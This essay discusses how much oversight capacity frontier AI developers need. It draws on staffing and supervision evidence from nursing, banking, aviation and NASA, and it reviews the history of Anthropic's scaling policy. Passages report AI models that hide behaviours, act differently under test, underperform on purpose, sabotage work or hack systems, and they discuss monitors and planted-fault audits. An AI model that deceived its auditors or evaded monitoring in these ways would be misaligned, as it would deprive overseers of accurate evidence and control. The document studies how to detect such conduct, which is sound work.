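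The Queensland ratios appear to have been worth the money. According to McHugh and colleagues, shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved the hospitals more than twice what the extra nurses cost, not counting the value of the lives saved.

A staffing law does not guarantee compliance, however. South Korea's standard of two nurses for every five patients was fairly low compared with other countries' standards, but *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* reports that only 63% of the country's larger hospitals met it in 2013.

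### Bank supervisors

Banks are a closer parallel to AI developers in that most of the evidence about their risks comes from inside the company, and a supervisor has to check whether it is right. The benefit of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them. In the United States, banks with poor supervisory ratings receive two to three times as many hours of attention as highly rated ones. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if supervision made banks riskier.

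*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks through twelve regional districts whose boundaries date from 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, and the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be one of the most important in its district, while a very similar bank in another district ranks far lower.

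Records of supervisors' working time from 2006 to 2014 showed that the top-ranked banks in each district, roughly the largest five, received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar banks in other districts that ranked lower there, and treated differences between them as the effect of extra supervision.

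The more closely supervised banks had 15–25% lower rates of bad loans and steadier earnings. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of earnings. This fall lowered the risk of default as much as raising the bank's capital by 1.5 to 2 percentage points would. The benefit was greater in downturns, when a bank failure would do the most damage.

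These banks did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. The evidence on shareholders' returns is less settled. Hirtle and colleagues reported in a 2016 summary of their work that stock returns fell in line with risk, but in their 2019 revision they found no meaningful difference in returns.

The matching cannot rule out every other explanation. The biggest bank in a region might also be safer because it has loyal customers or weaker competition. The comparison excludes the very largest American banks because they had no close match. Hirtle and colleagues could observe how many hours supervision took, but not how good it was. Still, more hours were associated with lower risk, which is evidence that an input measure can be informative.

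The bank supervision results suggest that more supervision helps, but they do not identify a number of hours below which a bank should have to stop lending. Queensland's ratios provide more direct evidence for a minimum, because the state set one and researchers measured what happened.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe on 8 March 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down after receiving false readings from a sensor.

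The FAA has delegated parts of its certification work to manufacturers, whose employees check compliance on its behalf. The agency therefore does not need to employ an expert on every component, but it must still know enough to decide what to delegate and to notice when a manufacturer has missed something.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined whether the FAA had that knowledge. The review panel included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities. Its chair told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FAA had deliberately kept staff who had worked on certifying the aircraft off the panel. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's plans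 for certifying it. It also found "undue pressures" on people who did the delegated work.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. World of Aviation reports that the inspector general also criticised the limited resources of the FAA's Boeing oversight office, which had 47 employees.

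The harshest official account, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" along with faulty engineering assumptions and Boeing's lack of openness. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, so the language may partly reflect politics. But the inspector general and the international panel agreed on the central problem, that the FAA did not understand the system it was certifying.

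The case is strong evidence that a product can pass an approved process when the overseers lack the knowledge to judge it. It is much weaker evidence about staff numbers. We can't know whether the certification would have gone differently with 100 employees instead of 47, and the extra staff might not have helped if they knew equally little about MCAS. Accident inquiries also tend to find weaknesses because investigators look for them. The Safety Directors' Forum's Organisational Capability Working Group, a British nuclear industry body, calls a lack of organisational capability a common theme in major accidents, including Bhopal and Fukushima. To know how much such weaknesses raise the risk, investigators would also have to look for them in organisations that had no accident.

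### What carries over to AI

A reactor crew's tasks change little from year to year, and a regulator can watch people perform them in a simulator before deciding how many people are needed. AI overseers' tasks change with each model, so a table setting the number of evaluators per model, like the NRC's table of operators per reactor, would probably be out of date within months.

The NRC's approach to new reactor designs is a better template. A developer could propose the staff it needs for a particular system and show through tests that they can do the work. But a reactor company can rely on an approved plan while the design and the work stay much the same, whereas a developer would need a new plan for almost every increase in capability. A process that took three years, as at Hinkley Point C, would be far too slow for a company that may be deciding on its next model a month after releasing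 the last.

Britain's control of staffing changes would be easier to apply to AI than a fixed minimum, because the regulator can compare a company with its own recent past and does not need one number that suits every company. When OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024, a regulator with the power of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation could have halted the change until the company explained who would take over the work. Such a rule would protect only the capacity a company already has. A developer that had always had too few evaluators could keep its staff constant and still fall further behind as its models improved.

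Fixed ratios transfer less well to AI. A nurse's workload rises with the number of patients, and a nurse could do about as much in 2018 as in 2016. In AI, software can quickly change how much one person can do, as Anvil did for red-teaming at Anthropic. A ratio might suit reading alerts, where the work grows with the number of cases, but it would need revision whenever the monitoring software changed.

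Researchers will also have more trouble measuring the benefits of staffing rules for AI. The Queensland study could detect a modest change in mortality because it covered nearly half a million patients. Suppose, for illustration, that each of twelve AI developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Together they would cause one about every eight years on average. If a staffing rule halved the risk, the average gap would grow to about 17 years, and it would take many decades to distinguish the improvement from luck. Large banks rarely fail, so Hirtle and colleagues measured bad loans and volatile earnings instead. Researchers could similarly measure the share of planted faults that overseers miss or the time they take to stop a model. These measures would be useful only if they predicted serious harm, which would be hard to confirm.

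The two cases also differ in who benefits from the spending. Queensland's public health system paid for the extra nurses and saved money through shorter stays and fewer readmissions. An AI developer would pay for more evaluators and any delay, but much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. The finding that nurse ratios saved more than they cost is therefore weak evidence about whether developers would adopt a minimum voluntarily.

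The 737 MAX case most closely resembles how developers currently oversee their models. Company employees do most of the testing, often under pressure to launch, and outsiders depend on what the company chooses to show them. New abilities can also arrive in what looks like an update to a familiar product. Outside evaluators would need to understand those changes themselves, because checking that Boeing had followed its own process would not have caught the problem with MCAS.

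AI overseers also have to allow for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem that reactor operators and nurses do not face. Banks can also present themselves favourably to supervisors, so the bank study is more relevant here than the nursing research. But bank supervisors broadly understand the methods and motives of the people they oversee, and they have had more than a century to learn how bankers hide bad loans.

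## Setting the minimum and checking that it is met

Nobody can enforce a rule requiring "enough oversight" without a way to tell when a company falls short. Whoever writes the rule has to choose what to measure, where to set the minimum, and who checks that companies meet it.

### Counting people and testing them

Input measures are the easier kind to use. A company can get the number of evaluators from its payroll, their hours from timesheets and their share of computing from data-centre logs. These figures are available before a training run starts, when there is no new model to test the team on. They can also give early warning, since a team may shrink some time before anyone notices it missing problems.

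However, a headcount doesn't measure skill. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, studied inspectors who look for flaws in equipment without damaging it. On a test that simulates their field work, the first-attempt pass rate of experienced, certified inspectors was rarely above 50%. Some of the flawed test pieces came from equipment that had been in service, so the low pass rate is hard to attribute to an artificial test. A rule that counted certified inspectors would have included those who failed.

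Public documents are even easier to count, because the checker needs no access to anyone's records. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the World Internet Conference (2026), uses them to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. It places each country in a tier on each of 22 indicators, based on answers to yes-or-no questions. Fewer than 40% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming and auditing AI systems, and only five had them for controlling deployment.

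These indicators could be adapted to companies, but they mostly record whether an arrangement exists or an action took place. A country can reach the top tier for red-teaming if it has pre-deployment assessments and its institutions have published test results, however much the testers missed. The researchers sensibly treated adopting a rule separately from carrying it out, but with the odd result that a country that has had no AI incidents cannot reach the top two tiers for incident reporting, which require official records of a specific incident. Drills would show how ready an organisation is before an accident happens.

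Performance measures include the share of planted faults a team finds, the share of alerts it answers in time, and the share of drills it passes. They take more work, because someone has to devise the faults, keep them secret and score the answers.

### Choosing the level and the number of faults

The level can start from the risk that a company is willing to accept after a model passes its tests. With p again standing for the chance of danger before testing, and r for the highest acceptable chance after a pass, rearranging the earlier formula gives the detection rate d that the testers need:

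d = 1 − r(1 − p) / (p(1 − r))

If r is 2%, the testers must catch 92% of dangerous models when the starting chance is 20%, and 98% when it is 50%. The starting chance is a guess, so the formula can't produce an objective minimum, but a company that uses it has to state its guess.

Testers must also decide how many planted faults are needed to show that a team meets the required level. NASA has long faced this question with inspections for cracks in spacecraft. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) explains that inspections of critical metal parts for human spaceflight must have a 90% chance of detecting a flaw, shown with 95% confidence. One approved method needs at least 29 specimens with flaws of the size in question.

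The number 29 comes from a short calculation. If a team finds 90% of faults and the faults are independent, its chance of finding all 29 is

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

A team at or below 90% would therefore get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. With 28 faults the chance would be 5.2%, slightly too high. The chance that a team with a perfect score is good enough also depends on how many weak teams take the test, so it may not be 95%.

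After a single miss, even a very good team has not shown 90%. The company can allow for misses by planting more faults. The table gives the number of faults it needs to plant to keep the same standard, and the chance that two good teams would pass.

| Misses allowed | Planted faults needed | Team that finds 95% passes | Team that finds 99% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
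| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% | 99% |

The test with 29 faults takes little work, but an excellent team would fail it a quarter of the time. The company also has to choose in advance how many misses it will allow. Suppose it plants 29 faults, the team misses one, and the company then adds 17 more to reach 46. A team that finds only 90% of faults now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 4.7% to 7.2%.

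The test also needs to include models that aren't dangerous. Koshti and colleagues point out that an inspector who calls everything a flaw will find every flaw. Likewise, an evaluator who declares every model dangerous would get a perfect score on a test that had only dangerous models, even though the verdicts would be useless.

The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent, which is hard to achieve. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. If a team's success depended only on the behaviour, a perfect score on all 56 would amount to 14 independent finds, enough to show with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least 81%. A perfect score on 29 hidden flaws in code would also be very little evidence that the team could recognise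 a model that underperforms on purpose.

### Why planted faults may be too easy

The AI agent's success in auditing these models depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviours. With its best tool and ten guesses per model, the agent succeeded 58% of the time overall. It succeeded 87% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received only the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing.

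Training a model on a narrow subject can also leave traces inside it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity on ordinary, unrelated text before and after such training. The difference often revealed what the training had been about. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A bad habit that a model picked up during broad training might leave no such trace. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, although in some cases the model then learned the narrow subject less well.

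*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that researchers could uncover false facts they had implanted in a model with a single question, by asking whether it had any "surprising beliefs". This worked because of quirks in the training documents. The paper recommends checking for such shortcuts before using a model in an auditing exercise.

Spacecraft inspectors have a useful rule that a planted flaw should give a signal no stronger than a natural one would. For AI, whoever prepares the test could try the known shortcuts first and throw out any fault those shortcuts expose. The set should include faults planted by several methods and reconstructions of real incidents. Each kind should have a separate score so that high scores on easy faults don't mask failure on hard ones.

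Even a realistic test may overstate the team's ability, because people know they are being tested. Koshti and colleagues report that inspectors have performed worse in practice than in testing, and recommend continuing to monitor the inspection process afterwards. An AI company could do this by hiding a few new faults in the team's normal work every week.

### A draft condition

Suppose a company wants its staff to start using a new model as an agent that can run code on internal systems. A capacity condition for this step, with illustrative levels, might look like this.

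| Part of the condition | What the company has to show or do |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | Within ten working days, they find at least 59 of 61 faults planted in versions of the new model and wrongly flag at most 2 of 61 clean versions. At least two people can run each test. |
| Red team | It finds more serious weaknesses in the controls around the model than an outside group with the same access and time. An outside judge scores both. |
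| Monitoring and interpretability tools | The monitor flags, and reviewers recognise, at least 59 of 61 staged harmful sessions in ordinary traffic. Any interpretability tool that the company counts must improve the evaluators' score. |
| Decision procedures | Staff or an automatic stop end at least 59 of 61 harmless test runs within ten minutes of an alert, at random hours. A senior person with no stake in the schedule can refuse approval. |
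| Expiry | Results lapse after six months, or sooner if the company adopts a more capable model, replaces the monitor or loses a fifth of its evaluators. |
| Failure | The new use does not begin, and older models stay within their existing limits. The company tells its board within a week. It may retest only with new faults, after showing what it has improved. |

The numbers correspond to a 90% detection rate, and the condition contains four tests of 61 cases each. If the results were independent, a company that gets 99% of cases right on each test would pass all four 91% of the time. With 29 cases per test and no misses allowed, it would pass all four only 31% of the time, so the larger tests avoid a lot of unnecessary delay.

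They also take more time. At four hours each, devising 61 faults and 61 harmful sessions would take 488 hours, or about twelve weeks of one person's time. There would be about two stop drills a day for a month, but each would take only a few minutes.

The requirement on interpretability tools exists because having a tool doesn't guarantee benefiting from it. In AuditBench, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the models. A tool meant to make models more honest reduced this to 22.3%. Other tools produced useful evidence on their own, but the agent used them too little or drew the wrong conclusions from the evidence.

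Parts of the draft follow an early interim version of a NASA inspection standard. Inspectors had to show that they could detect 90% of flaws before they could use a special method, and the result applied only to that inspector and that written procedure. The result expired after three years, which would be far too long for AI. An inspector who failed had to prove that their skills had improved before trying again. Without such a rule, a team that finds exactly 90% of faults would have about a 40% chance of passing the 61-fault test at least once in ten attempts.

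Quite possibly, no team could pass today. At AuditBench's best overall rate of 58%, evaluators would find about 35 of the 61 faults. AuditBench used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a limited budget for each investigation, so skilled staff with stronger tools should do better, but whether they would reach 90% is unknown. A company that fell short could take a smaller step, such as letting a few people use the model on an isolated system. It could also argue for a lower minimum, but then it should state the extra risk it is accepting.

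### Passing without the capacity

A company that has eight evaluators and needs twelve could make up the difference by changing the job titles of four product testers. It could also classify the computing power used for routine quality checks as oversight. An auditor can make this harder by counting only the hours people spent, and the computing power they used, on a fixed list of tasks. A stronger remedy is to follow NASA and credit people only for procedures on which they have passed a test. The draft avoids most of the problem because its only headcount requirement is that two people can run each test.

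Measuring performance creates a different temptation, to train the team on the test. Evaluators might learn to ask every model about its surprising beliefs and get worse at everything else. The people who write the faults should therefore work outside the team and retire each fault after use. They can also compare the team's scores on new and familiar kinds of fault. A much higher score on the familiar kinds would suggest that the team has learned the test. Blind testing also helps. Koshti and colleagues warn that inspectors who know where a flaw is may adjust their equipment to get the strongest signal. Similarly, an evaluator who knows which models contain faults could keep looking until they find something.

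Once a company passes, its managers may treat the minimum as a target and question paying for a team that finds all 61 faults when 59 is enough. Publishing the scores would give the company some reason to stay above the minimum. The minimum should also rise with the danger, although showing a higher detection rate takes much more testing. To show a rate of 98%, a team would need to find 149 faults without a miss. Requiring a review before staffing cuts, as British nuclear regulation does, would protect spare capacity in the meantime.

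Waivers are probably the most serious weakness, because the pressure to grant one is greatest when a launch is near and the team is most overworked. But a rule with no exceptions would be too rigid, because the company might, for example, need to use a new model quickly to fix a security hole. A waiver could require a signature from someone with no stake in the launch, limit the model to the urgent task and expire after two weeks. The company should report each waiver publicly as a failure to meet the minimum and include the score, so that outsiders can see that the minimum isn't working if, say, three launches in a row need waivers.

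### Who could check

Many large companies have internal auditors, who check whether the rest of the company follows its own rules. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers should have them too. Internal auditors work for the company but are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. A capacity condition would give the auditors something definite to check. They could compare staffing figures with work records, watch drills and confirm that nobody saw the planted faults beforehand.

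Schuett worries that people at AI companies may treat checks of their safeguards as a formality, since an honest finding that they are inadequate could stop a very profitable project. Auditors can look for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading internal documents. But senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Audits also delay releases. Schuett thinks auditing GPT-4's risk assessment could have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before release.

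Auditors have to test the controls as well as review the paperwork. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, yet it left known security holes open and attackers used them. An auditor who read only the procedures could have given Equifax a good report.

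Timing is also a problem. High-risk areas in most industries are audited about once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an average of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so about three models could come out between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, longer than the roughly one month OpenAI recently had between one model and a decision on the next. Auditors would have to collect test results continuously and finish most of their work before the company asks for approval.

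Outside assessors have less reason to please management and can compare several companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers assessments of a whole organisation at different levels of assurance, and discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay. A company that pays its own assessor can replace a strict one with a more agreeable one. A regulator could remove most of the pressure to be agreeable by choosing the assessor and charging the company a fee.

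Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. This would suit a capacity condition well. Outsiders could write the planted faults and score the answers, while internal auditors examined personnel files and other records too sensitive to send outside the company. Internal auditors who came from the safety teams should wait before auditing controls they helped design.

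A resident inspector works for a regulator but has a desk at the company, as the NRC's inspectors do at American nuclear plants. The inspector could call a drill at three in the morning, notice that half the evaluators had moved to another project, and see whether a waiver was urgent. An outside assessor who visits twice a year would miss much of this. The inspector would need access to secret systems and the power to report a failure before the capability step. Inspectors who spend years among the same colleagues may start to accept the company's shortcuts as normal, so the regulator should rotate them regularly. Placing two inspectors at each of the twelve companies with published frameworks would take 24 people, and the regulator would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the developers.

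## What company frameworks require of the company itself

Developers have written many of the existing oversight rules for themselves. These rules differ in what happens when oversight falls short. Under a binding condition, the company may not proceed to more capable AI. If it misses a public goal, it only has to say so. A general duty, such as providing "sufficient resources", sets no specific level, so outsiders can rarely prove a breach. A disclosure describes the company's oversight but doesn't commit the company to making it good enough.

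Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and logged the changes, so its promises are easy to track. The early versions had more binding conditions on the company's own oversight than the later ones.

### Tests before training in the 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to define the evaluations for it before first training an ASL-3 model, and to define those for each later level before training a model at the level below.

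If tests showed halfway through a training run that a model had reached ASL-3, Anthropic could not continue the run until someone had worked out how to recognise ASL-4. This condition was binding, so a company with nobody able to design tests for ASL-4 would have had to stop. It was still fairly weak, because a team can define a test without being able to run it well.

Anthropic also promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Taken literally, this covers a shortage of evaluators, since a company without enough of them can't carry out the required tests. The promise is close to a general capacity condition, but it includes no measure of the ability to comply, so Anthropic would have had to notice and admit the shortage itself.

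Some of the other 2023 requirements were about performance. For higher levels, Anthropic expected to need a "demonstrated inability to elicit catastrophic risks during red-teaming", not just a commitment to do red-teaming. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, it would also need a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks, where someone gets past the model's protections.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the original testing method also included an input measure, which was to use 1% of compute for elicitation. For a training run that occupied a whole computing cluster for 100 days, that would equal one day's use of the cluster. An auditor could have checked whether the company used this amount, though nobody could be sure it was the right amount.

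### How the conditions loosened

Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy after a year and reported in October 2024 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, that the evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer, and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these problems posed minimal risk.

The missing techniques are the most relevant to oversight capacity. One was best-of-N, in which testers let a model try a task several times and keep the best answer. If a model succeeds on 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. A team that allows only one attempt could therefore seriously underestimate what a persistent user could get from the model. The other technique was asking the model to reason step by step before answering,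 which was already well known by 2024. The company that wrote the first scaling policy left out some basic elicitation techniques in the policy's first year, although it voluntarily disclosed the gaps and began tracking them.

Anthropic responded partly by loosening the rules. It replaced the 1% figure with a requirement to match the effort potential attackers would make. This is a better standard in principle, because a determined attacker may spend far more than 1%, but it is much harder to check. The company also stopped using tests its board had approved in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. A strict capacity condition would have required the company to keep the standard and delay the next model until the team could meet it.

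In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, so the promise added needless complexity. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The objection to levels is reasonable, but the company could have promised to have tests ready for any threshold its next model might plausibly reach.

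The original promise probably never delayed a model. Six weeks after the company dropped it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still placed all the company's models at ASL-2, so none had officially reached the level at which the promise would have applied.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic still had to identify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This rule helps when evaluators know that their tests are inconclusive, but not when a weak team wrongly believes that its tests are conclusive. A capacity condition addresses that danger.

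By February 2026, evaluators were having trouble determining whether Anthropic's models had reached one of the thresholds in its policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised when it released the previous model. The report was a sensible precaution because it included some of the analysis the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that threshold.

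### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moves the stronger protections into the second group and drops the general commitment to pause.

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic expected of its evaluators. In 2023, it had promised to define the next tests before training. In 2026, it wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It instead recommended that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. A developer that followed this recommendation strictly would need capable evaluators to produce good evidence. But the developer's own leaders decide whether the argument is strong enough, unless an outside body does. Anthropic would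 ideally like third parties to make that decision for the whole industry.

Anthropic's old pause commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, so its decision to drop the promise worried them less than others.

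They first reacted badly to version 3.0, then came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option because a company that relies on an exception has a reason to argue that its models add little risk, even when they add a lot. They also value the new Risk Reports, and noted in March 2026 that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

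The incentive problem they describe in the old policy could also arise with capacity conditions. A company that must pause or pay for expensive protections once a model crosses a threshold has a reason not to announce that the model has crossed it. Likewise, a company that must hold back a model when its evaluators fail a test has a reason to make the test easy. Capacity conditions can still work, but this incentive makes it more important for outsiders to score the tests.

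Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest minimum staffing for its safety goals and mandatory board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. They also think Anthropic could commit to working with outside reviewers, which would encourage people to set up review organisations. A developer could adopt these modest measures without waiting for its competitors.

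*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more critical commentary by Mowshowitz (thezvi), argues that the rewrite removed the mechanisms that kept Anthropic physically able to pause, and that the company might now be unprepared to do so. This is a good point about oversight capacity, because a company that has never planned for a pause may not know which runs it can safely interrupt or who would tell its customers. In 2025, Anthropic had committed to developing internal safety procedures for incidents, but none of the eight governance commitments in version 3.4 is about such procedures. The company's separate compliance document for its legal obligations may cover them.

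Later events suggest that Anthropic can still pause for short periods. In August 2026 it saw no need to copy OpenAI's pause. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that by early September the company had revealed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. The criticism therefore applies more to the missing commitment than to the company's ability to pause, at least for a few weeks.

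thezvi also objects that the policy has no gate before deployment, so that Anthropic "can just release things". This is slightly too strong, because the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions. But there is no fixed standard that the evidence must meet before the officer says yes.

### The policy in July 2026

The table compares Anthropic's 2023 policy with its July 2026 policy and the safety roadmap that accompanies it.

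| Component | 2023 | 2026 | Kind of rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Define the next level's tests before training | Publish evaluation results and the reasoning behind decisions in Risk Reports | Disclosure |
| Red team | Experts must find no risk of catastrophe before an ASL-3 release | Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty participants | Public goal, met in October |
| Monitoring and interpretability tools | Check for warning signs during training, and have automated detection of misuse before an ASL-3 release | Reach an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027 | Public goal |
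| Decision procedures | Pause if the company cannot follow its safety procedures | The officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" | General duty |

All the 2023 entries were binding conditions, although the red-teaming entry was mainly a condition on the safeguards. None of the four main rules in the 2026 version stops the company from building more capable AI. Neither version sets a minimum number of evaluators or a detection rate they must reach.

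Some of the weaker rules could still have a large effect. When Anthropic describes a protection in a Risk Report, it must either keep its future practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use, including a section on the system's limitations. If the report also gave the number of people reviewing alerts, the company might have to disclose a later cut. This would resemble Britain's control of staffing changes at nuclear sites, except that readers would usually learn of the cut afterwards and nobody could stop it.

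Another clause could spread good oversight between companies. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a much better protection at a similar or lower cost, it must make "a significant effort" to match it. OpenAI's automatic stop for a model that reaches the internet might qualify. But Anthropic does not have to delay anything while it catches up, and may struggle to get strong evidence about a rival's internal tools.

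Anthropic recommends stricter rules to the industry on who can override a safeguard than it applies to itself. It recommends that developers whose models can dramatically accelerate AI research restrict the ability of all employees, including the chief executive, to get around the internal rules on using models. Anthropic's own chief executive is one of the two people who decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. Judging a report is a different power from getting around the rules, but requiring more than two approvals for the riskiest models would be consistent with the recommendation.

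Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and removed references to cyber operations, perhaps because Anthropic now thinks these are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. A capacity condition tied to the remaining thresholds would not require anyone at Anthropic to be good at testing for destructive hacking, even though its models broke into other companies' systems during tests.

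The only clear headcount is Anthropic's minimum of 200 employees who receive each full Risk Report. Until July 2026, Anthropic gave the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed access to protect very sensitive information as the company grows, and other cleared staff still receive a version with few redactions. A group of 200 could include many kinds of expert, but Anthropic does not promise that it will include any, or that the readers will have time to check the report.

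Anthropic can also change any of these rules quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The company issued five versions between the start of 2026 and early July. Many of the changes were minor or added checks, but the same process could remove a capacity condition on the day it would have held back a model. A company could prevent this by requiring, say, 90 days' notice before weakening such a condition.

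### Goals that were due after the threshold

Anthropic ties most of its goals for its own oversight to the point when models can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. It counts a doubling of the pace of progress as dramatic acceleration. In the company's example, computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold improvement in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Overseers would then have one year instead of two to prepare for the same models.

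In July, the company clarified that a steady pace of progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI did much of the work to maintain it. If progress from new chips slowed and AI systems doing research made up the difference, human overseers would have to deal with far more research that no human had done, but the threshold would not register the change. The definition makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration, but it is less suitable for deciding when oversight needs to improve.

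Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, seven weeks before its "eyes on everything" monitoring goal was due. In its roadmap, Anthropic had considered such models plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. It met the threshold slightly earlier than that but left the monitoring deadline unchanged. Under a capacity condition, the company would have had to meet the monitoring goal before using such models for research. Currently, it can miss the deadline and keep using them, provided that it reports this.

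For this goal, Anthropic promises comprehensive records of its AI development but doesn't say how it will measure "comprehensive". It could measure this by having staff carry out harmless but suspicious activities in obscure parts of its systems and counting how many appear in the records. Such a test might find gaps like the transcripts the company overlooked after its hacking incidents. The roadmap has a related goal, with the same deadline, to build a system that investigates coordinated misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

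Three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had retired another oversight goal. The goal was to check its training data systematically, assess its models' alignment partly through interpretability, and test its methods on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes mixed results. The company made interpretability an important part of its assessments and reported evidence from it in all recent system cards. It tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It stopped routinely checking the training data because the process found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

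Anthropic designed this check to look for conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so finding nothing could mean either that the data were clean or that Claude was a poor judge of them. Stopping a check that finds nothing can save staff time, but staff could first have added some bad examples to the data to see whether Claude detected them.

Under the retired goal, Anthropic planned to complete the assessments before releasing a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. For new internal uses, however, the rule was that the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the audit is finished, as long as the company completes it and seeks approval again within a reasonable time. This is nearly the reverse of a capacity condition, since a slow audit team would not delay the company's own use of a new model. One practical reason for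 the exception is that auditors may learn a lot from seeing how a model behaves in real work. A limit on the number of users and a fixed deadline would have kept much of that benefit.

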